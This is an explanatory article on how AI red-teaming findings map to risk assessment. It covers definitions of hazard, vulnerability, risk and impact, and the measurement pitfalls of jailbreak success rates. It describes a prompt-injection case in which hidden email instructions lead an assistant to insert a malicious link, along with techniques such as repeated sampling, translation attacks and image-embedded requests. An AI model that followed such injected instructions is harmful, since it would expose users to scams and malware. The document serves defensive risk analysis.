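# From AI red-teaming findings to risk assessment: linking vulnerabilities to real-world impacts

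## What vulnerability, risk and impact mean

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or do harm. The practice comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker so that defenders can find weak points before real attackers do. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, initially to look for conventional security flaws and ways to evade older machine-learning classifiers. The team's work has since expanded to chatbots, image generators and assistants that act on a user's behalf. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

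Red-teaming exercises produce findings, each of which records one failure and the conditions under which it occurred. For example, a finding might be that, on the third attempt and with its content filter on, a chatbot gave out instructions it should have withheld. A risk assessment estimates how likely harm is and how bad it would be, then helps someone decide what to do. Getting from findings to that estimate is hard, partly because specialists use "vulnerability", "risk" and "impact" to mean different things, sometimes within one document.

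Even "red-teaming" is loosely defined. *AI Red Teaming*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which taken literally would exclude Microsoft's in-house team. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop held to inform British policy, where one theme was how loosely the AI community uses the term. For connecting findings to harm, what the testers tested matters much more than who employs them.

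### Models and systems

A model is a trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. An AI system is a model together with its tools, interface, safeguards and setting of use. An email program that drafts replies and a hospital's record summariser are different systems, but both may use the same model.

Weaknesses can lie in the model or in the system around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service, built on generative AI, that used an outdated version of an ordinary video software component. An attacker could have exploited the component to reach internal resources. The developers updated it and cut it off from the network; neither the flaw nor the fix involved the model. An attack that works against a bare model may also fail against a product that filters its inputs. A finding about a model therefore doesn't establish that the whole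 system is vulnerable, and testers need to record which of the two they tested.

### The stages of a risk assessment programme

Risk management is much older than AI and has standard stages. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, groups three of them under "risk assessment". Identification lists what could go wrong. Analysis estimates how likely each item is and what its consequences would be. Evaluation compares the results with criteria the organisation has set, to determine which risks it will accept. Treatment follows assessment and covers whatever the organisation does to lower a risk. Monitoring and review then continue for as long as the system is in use. An organisation that keeps all five stages going has a risk assessment programme. The standard suits organisations of any size or sector, though ISO notes that they cannot use it for certification.

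Evaluation needs a criterion from outside the test results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, does not prescribe a level of tolerance. It uses the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after treatment, which users are still exposed to.

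Red-teaming mainly helps identify risks. It can also contribute to analysis if testers repeat an attack enough times to see how often it works, and it is useful again after treatment, to check whether the fix works. It doesn't cover the other steps. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks, and separate product teams develop the mitigations. Hicks and colleagues note more generally that red-teaming is one tool among several and not a governance mechanism in itself.

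### Five terms

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses an ocean crossing to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

The picture stretches to cover the other terms:

- A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. In AI the usual example is a dangerous capability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon.
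- A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or system that makes a failure possible. In the rowboat it would be a bad seam; in a chatbot it might be safety training that gives way under certain kinds of request.
- Exposure is how often people or assets meet the conditions in which a failure could harm them: how often anyone takes the boat out, and in what weather.
- Risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with the size of its consequences.
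- Impact is what actually happens to people, organisations or society as a result. Somebody drowns, or the cargo is lost.

Kaplan and Garrick relate risk to hazard with a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards. It shows that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The equation should not be used to calculate risk numerically.

The definition of risk above follows NIST, which describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and "the magnitude or degree of the consequences". NIST adapted the wording from ISO 31000. The consequences may be good or bad, though most risk work concerns the bad ones. Harm can also extend beyond users, and NIST's list of those affected includes individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST is now revising the framework. According to the current online edition of NIST's *Artificial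 Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, a list that does not include the definition of risk.

"Composite" leaves open how to combine the two parts. Engineers often multiply. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from a university textbook, gives the common version, in which risk is the probability of an undesired event times its consequences, so that the answer comes out in, for example, euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. They held that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

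$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Multiplying probability by consequence loses information. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million both give a product of $100, but a small firm could easily absorb the first loss and would not survive the second. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

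In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities, $\{(s_i, x_i)\}$. A red-team finding with a severity rating has the same form, because it describes something that can happen and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is.

They also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of red-team attempts that succeed. They use probability to mean the degree of confidence that the evidence supports, and apply it to events that nobody has run as an experiment, such as a particular company losing its customer data next year. A laboratory frequency is evidence for such a probability, but the two are different quantities.

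Finally, risk as they define it is relative to what the observer knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox by other people. Not knowing this, he would have said there was no risk in reaching in. A red-team finding likewise changes the estimate of a system's risk without changing the system.

### A scammer's message to an email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues organise their findings with an ontology, a fixed set of labels for the parts of an attack. In their example, an assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to put a malicious link in its output.

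| Label | What it covers | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An email assistant built on a language model |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | A scammer |
| Technique | The method of attack | Prompt injection through a document: instructions hidden in material that the assistant reads |
| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to separate the system's instructions from the user's data |
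| Impact | The downstream result | Depends on the link: stolen data, or malware on the user's computer |

These five labels are the main ones, but the full ontology also places each technique within a broader tactic and a reproducible procedure. It also allows one attack to involve several weaknesses and have several impacts.

The scammer gains nothing unless several things happen. The message has to get past the mail filter, and the user has to ask for a summary. The model has to treat the hidden text as an instruction, which it may not do every time, and the link has to pass any check on the output. Then the user has to click the link, and the computer's defences have to let the download through. A red team can stop as soon as the link appears, because it has shown the weakness by then and there is no real victim to click it.

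Kaplan and Garrick's triplets show how much is still missing at that point. The invented figures below cover one company over one year and group the possible outcomes by the worst event that year.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Chance of damage at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link appears and nobody is taken in | 0.30 | $100 of staff time | 0.342 |
| One employee clicks and loses the data in one account | 0.04 | $20,000 | 0.042 |
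| Malware spreads through the company | 0.002 | $3 million | 0.002 |

Kaplan and Garrick call the last column, plotted against the damage, a risk curve. The expected loss is $6,830, of which $6,000 comes from the least likely row. All three rows begin with the event that the red team demonstrated. The demonstration establishes that the rows belong in the table, which may have been a matter of opinion before the test, but it doesn't determine any of the numbers.

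A careful analyst would add a fourth row for scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick recommend this "other" category, with its own probability, in reply to critics who distrust any finite list of scenarios. Red-teaming is one of the better ways to discover such scenarios so that they can be listed in their own rows.

### Where usage conflicts

The Society for Risk Analysis once appointed a committee to define "risk". According to Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the committee gave up after four years and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them clearly. The AI literature has the same problem, and "impact" is at least as poorly defined as "risk".

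Bullwinkel and colleagues define impact as the downstream result of an attack, giving the "generation of harmful content" as an example. In one of their case studies, a model that accepts images produces material that could help with a crime, and the listed impact is the generation of illegal content, though only the team saw it. In another, they connect a language model to speech software to test whether it could run telephone-style scams, and the listed impact is a user falling victim and suffering financial loss or identity theft. The term therefore covers both observed outputs and hypothetical losses. There is a practical case for counting content as an impact, because a red team can observe it, unlike a hypothetical user's loss, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has helped define the categories of content it cares about.

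NIST distinguishes risk from impact differently. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests applications against guardrails, which are stated rules about what an application may release and what it must withhold. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) calls any violation of these rules a "materialized risk", whether the application releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. One scenario uses television plot spoilers as a harmless stand-in for confidential information, so a chatbot giving away an ending counts as a materialized risk. The glossary to NIST's report on the ARIA pilot (2025) defines "impact" as a "real-world failure or opportunity that results from risks".

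A chatbot that prints forbidden text has therefore caused an "impact" in Microsoft's terminology and a "materialized risk" in ARIA's. Neither term is ideal. ARIA's fits poorly with NIST's own definition of risk as a composite of probability and magnitude, because only an event can materialize. It may also lead casual readers to think that harm has occurred, which Schwartz and colleagues plainly don't intend.

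From here on, "impact" has the narrower meaning, close to NIST's, of what actually happens to people, organisations or society. A "guardrail violation" is an output or action that breaks a stated rule, whatever its consequences. The main reason for using the narrower meaning of impact is that it separates what a test can observe from what it can't. If harmful content already counts as impact, a red team that elicits it has measured the impact, and the likelihood of harm is overlooked. The narrower meaning also matches Kaplan and Garrick's $x_i$, which is a measure of damage.

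Separating output from harm has the drawback of seeming pedantic when the two are very close. Microsoft's categories include child abuse material, and a sexual image of a real child wrongs that child whether or not anyone acts on it afterwards. The definitions can cover this case because something has happened to a person, and an assessor who waited for evidence of later effects would have misunderstood the distinction.

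### Four hard cases

A model can have a vulnerability that no user can reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the vision model in their case study usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when the request was inside an image. In a product that accepts only text, the model would still have this vulnerability, but users couldn't trigger it, so exposure and risk by this route would be close to nil. The risk could still grow, because someone may later add image uploads. NIST warns that risks can be latent at one time and increase as a system changes. A risk register should therefore keep the finding, note that it depends on image input, and flag it for review whenever the product's inputs change. Until then, it should rank below weaknesses that any customer could stumble on.

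Harm can also come from ordinary use, without an attacker, which is easy to overlook because red-teaming has its background in security. Bullwinkel and colleagues posed as users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one or who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. They also asked an image generator for pictures of, for example, a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. No one in these scenarios wants the system to fail. The definition of vulnerability above still covers these cases because it mentions failure but not attack. Microsoft's labels fit them less well. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics, which can only describe what the tester was doing.

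Bullwinkel and colleagues add that when an innocent user and a determined attacker obtain the same harmful content, the innocent case is "probably worse". They don't argue the point at length, but one possible reason is exposure, since most products have far more ordinary users than attackers, and ordinary users aren't prepared for what they see. The judgement would not hold in every case, for example with instructions that help to build a weapon, where the determined attacker is the only concern.

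In the third case the output stays the same and the setting changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model that helps with creative writing with the same model summarising patient records. Suppose the model invents the same drug dose in both settings. The weakness and the output are identical, but the dose is only a fictional detail in a short story and could end up in a prescription if it appears in a patient's record. A model on its own therefore has vulnerabilities and may present hazards, but it has no single level of risk, because risk depends on the system and the setting in which it is used. This is a problem for developers, who sell one model into thousands of settings, and for the businesses that buy it, which, according to NIST, may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*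 (2026), a draft released for comment in August 2026, also favours case-by-case testing. It offers a method for building custom evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

The last case is the hardest to fit to the definitions, because many trivial failures can add up to a large harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an email assistant writes 20 million summaries a day, that one in 10,000 omits a date or a sum of money, and that each omission wastes ten minutes of the reader's time. That makes 2,000 failures and about 330 lost hours a day, or some 120,000 hours a year. A red team that found one of these failures would correctly rate it trivial. The solution is to define the scenario at the right scale. "A summary omits a date" and "over a year, the assistant omits a date from one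 in 10,000 summaries" are different entries in Kaplan and Garrick's list, and only the second has a consequence large enough to matter in a risk assessment.

Lost hours can be added up, but some harms are more than the sum of individual incidents. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary is unremarkable, since many offices look like that. The harm, if there is one, lies in the pattern across millions of pictures and in what people come to expect from it. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that people at first find helpful but that gradually weakens their ability to make decisions for themselves. Red-teaming exercises built around sessions and single failures tend to miss such effects, and Hicks and colleagues list chronic risks, along with unknown ones, among the things red-teaming is poor at identifying. The vocabulary of vulnerability, risk and impact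 can describe slow, diffuse impacts, but finding them takes methods other than red-teaming.

### From "it can fail" to "it is dangerous"

Reports of red-team exercises often invite a short argument. Testers made the system do something harmful; therefore the system is dangerous. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise as it stands. Laid out in full, the argument needs at least these further premises:

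1. The system that the testers broke is the one that people use, with the same tools, filters and permissions.
2. Someone outside the test will bring about the same conditions, by accident or because the attack is worth its cost.
3. The output reaches a person, or another program, that believes it or acts on it.
4. The action does damage that no other safeguard prevents.
5. The damage goes beyond what would have happened without the system.
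6. The likelihood and the size of the damage, taken together, exceed what the organisation or society is prepared to tolerate.

The middle of this list is close to a point that Schwartz and colleagues make about tests in general. For them, knowing that a system produced a given output is only the first step, and an assessor must also learn whether anyone is exposed to the output, how they understand and use it, and what the effect is. The premise about what would have happened anyway concerns baseline risk, the risk that would exist without the AI system. Scammers sent malicious links before email assistants existed, so only the increase in risk should be attributed to the assistant. The premise about tolerance is different because calling a system dangerous means judging it against a standard, which testing cannot supply.

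Each premise matters more for some findings than for others. For the email assistant, the premises about clicking and about the other defences are the doubtful ones, because a scammer's motive is hardly in question and the attack takes little more than an email. For a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, the argument is mostly about baseline risk, since the same facts may be available in a library. For a chatbot that answers a suicidal user badly, the second premise requires no attacker and is close to certain for any popular product.

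An assessor also does not need firm evidence for all six before acting. When the possible damage is very large, a small probability is enough to justify a response, and NIST advises that development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present" until someone can manage them. Even then, a red-team finding is not evidence for the items it doesn't cover. Concluding that a system is safe because the red team found nothing also means assuming that the testers tried what real users and attackers will try, and that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row is nearly empty.

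## What a red-team success rate measures

People use red-team results either as existence proofs or as measurements. An existence proof shows that a failure can happen, and one success is enough. A measurement shows how often the failure happens, usually as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or goals that count as successful under a stated rule. A measurement needs a denominator, a counting rule, and some reason to think that the tested cases resemble the ones that matter outside the test.

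The success rate is often the only number in a red-team report, so an assessor who needs a probability will be tempted to use it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the rate estimates.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. Their running example is the jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The argument goes roughly as follows:

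1. Anyone who says that system A is safer than system B because its success rate is lower is making a claim about more than the prompts in the test.
2. The claim therefore concerns an underlying quantity, called the estimand, which the observed rate only estimates.
3. Comparing two rates is meaningful if their estimands are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand ("measurement validity").
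4. Published comparisons often fail one of these conditions or both.
5. Many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, therefore lack support.

"From AI red-teaming findings to risk assessment" explains estimands with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors use those percentages to estimate how future patients would fare, which is what they care about. Nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however large the trial, because the estimands differ.

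In red-teaming the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal. It has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, what resources and access the attacker has, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single verdict. If any success among $K$ attempts is enough, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k = 1, \ldots, K} s(R_k; P) = 1\right]$$

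Here $P$ is a harmful request drawn from a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, $R_k$ is the system's response on attempt $k$, and $s$ is the ideal success criterion, equal to 1 when the response is of the undesirable kind. A test replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a finite list of requests and $s$ with a judge, usually a program but sometimes a person.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The claim that comparisons *often* fail is empirical, and Chouldechova and colleagues support it with well-known papers and their own experiments. They don't count failures across the literature, so it is unclear how often comparisons fail, but the examples are striking enough that a reader should check any particular comparison before trusting it.

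Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a useful number. For example, a red team could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure its rate perfectly, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Attempts and goals

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, and 0.31 for an older attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack generated 392 responses for every goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. The older attack generated one response per goal. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

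They then reran the experiment to see whether the settings themselves mattered. With one response per goal, the success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). When any success among 49 responses counted, the rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. The average barely changed, but even a small chance per response makes at least one success in 49 much more likely.

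Repetition alone can be a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing roughly 50 attempts each, with a baseline of asking each harmful question once, unaltered. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered questions 50 times at high temperature on one of the safest models in that study and got a success rate of 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored less than 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from the extra attempts.

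Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. When they limited both attacks to five candidate responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone.

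The choice of goals is a less obvious problem. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" questions, ten for each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy and concluded that answering would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a list may show only that a model answers legitimate questions.

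Comparisons of success rates between categories have a similar weakness, since the test questions about crime may be harder to get answered than those about adult content. The comparisons would make sense if the goals in each category were representative of the requests people send to a deployed system. A risk assessor needs the success rate on those requests anyway, and lists of test prompts seldom provide it.

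### Judge error

Nguyen and colleagues show how much can depend on the judge. They scored an attack that translates requests into languages the models handle poorly, and pooled the results from all three models:

| Judge | What it checks | Goals counted as achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Whether the response lacks stock phrases of refusal | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | Whether the response resembles those that people rated as harmful | 62.7% |
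| Language model with written criteria | Whether the response complies, and how specific and convincing it is | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. Disagreement between judges doesn't by itself show which is wrong, because they may use different definitions of success, but the keyword judge was clearly wrong to count these translations as successes.

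A judge that makes errors reports, on average, a rate of

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system's responses, and 90% and 30% on the other's. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

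Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack on two Claude models using two different judges. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The labelled responses were all ones that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so they were probably harder than average, and the judges may do much better on the plain refusals that make up most of a test. The flagged responses are the ones that produce a success rate, however, and many of them were harmless. (The paper's counts make 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but it prints the percentages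 the other way round.)

It corrects the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack generates many responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% and independent errors would wrongly mark about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt failed.

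This also affects existence proofs, because a wrongly flagged response doesn't show that a failure is possible. Somebody should therefore read the flagged response, which takes little work, far less than reading enough responses to correct a rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, including the attacker's goals and conditions, and estimate quantities whose comparison would support the intended conclusion. They also recommend checking that complying with each test request would be a failure, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack, correcting the success rates where those errors differ. Nguyen and colleagues would add a baseline of unaltered requests with the same number of attempts, and a curve showing how the success rate grows with more attempts.

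### From a 60% success rate to 17 sessions

A hypothetical example shows why such a curve would help a risk assessor. A red team reports that it achieved 60% of its goals against a chatbot, counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeded. The assessor expects 100 hostile sessions a month, each with a user making ten attempts at one goal, and wants to estimate how many sessions will contain a guardrail violation.

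If attempts are independent and all goals are equally difficult, each attempt has the same probability of success $p$, and

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50} = 0.60, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.018$$

Each attempt therefore succeeds about 1.8% of the time. The probability of at least one success in a session of ten attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^{10} \approx 0.167$, or about 17 sessions in 100. Applying the 60% directly would give 60. Neither figure measures whether any of the violations harms anyone.

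The answer of 17 depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below is consistent with the same reported 60%:

| What is true of the attacks | Sessions with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and goals equally difficult | 17 |
| The same, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses | 8 |
| 60% of goals succeed on one attempt in five and the rest never do; users stick to one goal | 54 |
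| The same mixture of goals, but users pick a new goal at random for every attempt | 72 |
| The red team needed more than ten attempts to find an approach that works, and users start from scratch | 0 |

Some requests are usually much easier to get past a model than others. If attempts at a given goal are independent and users stick to one goal, this variation can only raise the estimate above 17, because attackers achieve the easy goals early and ten attempts achieve most of what 50 would. Extrapolating from one attempt to many has the opposite bias, and overestimates success if it assumes that all goals are equally difficult. Under that assumption, an average success rate of 2% per attempt would become 64% over 50 attempts, but it would stay at 2% if 2% of goals always succeeded and the others never did.

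*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for the variation by giving each request its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. It also treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts that each use a random request. The rows with 54 and 72 sessions differ in this way. A user who wants something specific may have to keep trying a hard request, while a user who would accept any violation soon comes across an easy one.

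A stricter success rule would help tell the rows apart. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successfully attacked only if *every* attempt succeeds. If every attempt on every goal had a 1.8% chance of success, the rate under this rule would be practically zero after three attempts. If attacks on 60% of goals succeeded every time, the rate would stay at 60% regardless of the number of attempts.

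Attempts are not independent when attackers learn from earlier ones. A human tester reads each refusal and changes the next message, so later attempts are better, and the first ten of 50 may all fail. But if someone publishes an approach that works, users who copy it get the benefit of all 50 attempts on their first try. The number of sessions with a violation could then approach 60, or exceed it if those users favour the goals the approach works for.

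The red team could have avoided much of this guesswork by recording the attempt on which each goal first succeeded. The assessor could then see what share of goals were achieved within ten attempts. She would still have to consider whether real users have the same goals and skill as the testers, and she would need a source other than the red team for the figure of 100 hostile sessions.

### How instructions shape what testers find

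The wording of the instructions given to testers affects both what they look for and how often they succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. They found that instructions vary along 13 dimensions. Their length ranges from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some ask for any bad behaviour, while others name one risk and list its subcategories. Time limits in the exercises range from 30 minutes to two weeks.

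They then ran an experiment with AI agents as the testers. They took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model revised each set to target autonomy harm, physical harm or psychological harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the broad category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed also emphasised instructions for making a specific poison. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target models, using the same method and judge throughout. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced valid results.

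| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Target harm: broad / intermediate / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harms: without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as attacker or target. Results also varied between harms, which the averages don't show. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm. On the largest target model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with more detailed ones, probably because explicit requests triggered refusals.

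Feffer and colleagues assigned the type of harm and the level of detail experimentally, so those results are firmer than the ones for length, examples and definitions, which they did not vary independently. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original documents they came from, so something else about those documents may explain the difference. The statistical model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. AI agents also may not respond to instructions as people do, so Feffer and colleagues want the work to motivate studies with human testers.

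Even so, the differences are large enough to matter. In Feffer and colleagues' model, a typical change of target harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Some of this reflects a change in what the rate measures rather than measurement error, because testers with broader instructions pursue different and perhaps milder goals. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their rates pool outputs of varying severity. They call a success rate reported without the instructions "uninterpretable"; an assessor can't tell what range of goals it covers. Where the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest describing the instructions along the 13 dimensions instead.

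### What a clean result can show

If a red team makes $N$ independent attempts at a goal and all of them fail, the probability of success per attempt is unlikely to be high, but it could still be well above zero. Setting a tighter upper limit on that probability takes more attempts. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) examines how confident one can be, after a run of failed attacks on computer processors, that the success probability lies below a given value.

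If 50 attempts in a row fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is about 5.8% per attempt, because at that rate 50 straight failures would happen one time in 20. In the earlier example, that rate would mean violations in about 45 of the 100 hostile sessions. About 300 straight failures would lower the limit to 1%, which would still allow violations in about ten sessions.

A success rate of zero is even weaker evidence of safety when each request is tried only a few times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, and took one response to each. All three judges reported a success rate of zero. In a follow-up, they sampled 100 responses to each request at their software's default temperature, and the judges counted 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests as successful. An informal manual review put the figure at around 42%, since many of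 the flagged responses were incoherent. They leave open how much of the increase is real. But even if the lowest estimate is right, the first test missed failures on about two in five requests.

These limits also apply only to what the testers tried. Fifty failures with one technique are weak evidence about another technique, and no evidence about harms outside the instructions. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". A clean result is still evidence of safety, but how much it should lower an estimate of risk depends on how thorough the test was and what the assessor believed beforehand. It is most informative when the report lists the goals, the techniques and the number of attempts at each.

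### Findings without a rate

A red-teamer might object that much of the best red-teaming never tries to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exempt exercises meant as existence proofs from their criticism. They value these exercises for finding "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody had thought to look for. They also cite Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. On that view, testers must discover that a kind of failure exists before anyone can write a test to count it.

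Many decisions don't require a success rate. The developers of the video service in Bullwinkel and colleagues' case study could replace the outdated component without knowing how often an attack on it would succeed. An easy fix for a serious weakness is worth making at almost any probability. Unlike a percentage, a written account of a failure can also explain how it happened, which is usually what an engineer needs to know to fix it.

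The reply is weaker when money or time is short. A team that can fix only three of 20 weaknesses this month has to decide which matter most, based partly on frequency. The reply is also weaker when the team checks whether a fix worked. If an attack succeeded once before the fix and failed once after it, the fix may have done nothing, since an attack that works on one attempt in five would usually fail the next time anyway. To find out, the team has to repeat the attack many times before and after the fix, with the same goals, the same number of attempts and a judge whose errors it has checked on both versions.

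## From a model's output to an effect on people

Red-team success rates count a model's outputs. An output has an impact only if someone encounters it, interprets it, acts on it, and then suffers or causes a consequence that existing controls fail to stop. NIST designed its ARIA programme to observe some of these later steps as well as the output. Schwartz and colleagues write that one of the programme's aims is to "link specific AI risks to specific impacts". The pilot, which NIST published in November 2025, partly achieved this aim.

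### A thousand recipes

Suppose that 1,000 people with nut allergies each ask a meal-planning application for a recipe. With invented figures, the steps might go like this:

1. The application gives 50 of them a recipe that contains nuts.
2. Forty of the 50 see the nuts in the list of ingredients. The other ten don't.
3. Six of those ten cook the dish.
4. Four of the six read an allergy warning on a packet and stop. The other two eat nuts.

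In symbols, with $E$ for being exposed to a faulty recipe, $M$ for missing the fault, $A$ for acting on the recipe and $F$ for the failure of every remaining control,

$$P(\text{impact}) = P(E) \cdot P(M \mid E) \cdot P(A \mid E, M) \cdot P(F \mid E, M, A)$$

which here is $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.33$, or about two in 1,000. A red team or a benchmark can help with the first term. The others depend on people and on their surroundings.

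The vertical bars matter because each probability applies only to the people who reached that step. Only six in 1,000 users cook a dish with nuts in it, because most users who get a faulty recipe spot the nuts first. If a survey found that 60% of all users intend to cook what the application suggests, multiplying 5% by 60% would wrongly give 30. A second application might also give out 50 faulty recipes, but always with the nuts in a sauce that few people know contains them. If nobody notices and the later steps stay the same, ten people eat nuts instead of two, so the second application does five times the harm with the same rate of guardrail violations.

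Obvious failures may therefore cause less harm than we would expect from their number, at least when the user is the one at risk. The reverse is true when the user is a scammer, who wants the output and will check that it works. A person who acts on the output can also harm someone else, as when a parent cooks for a child.

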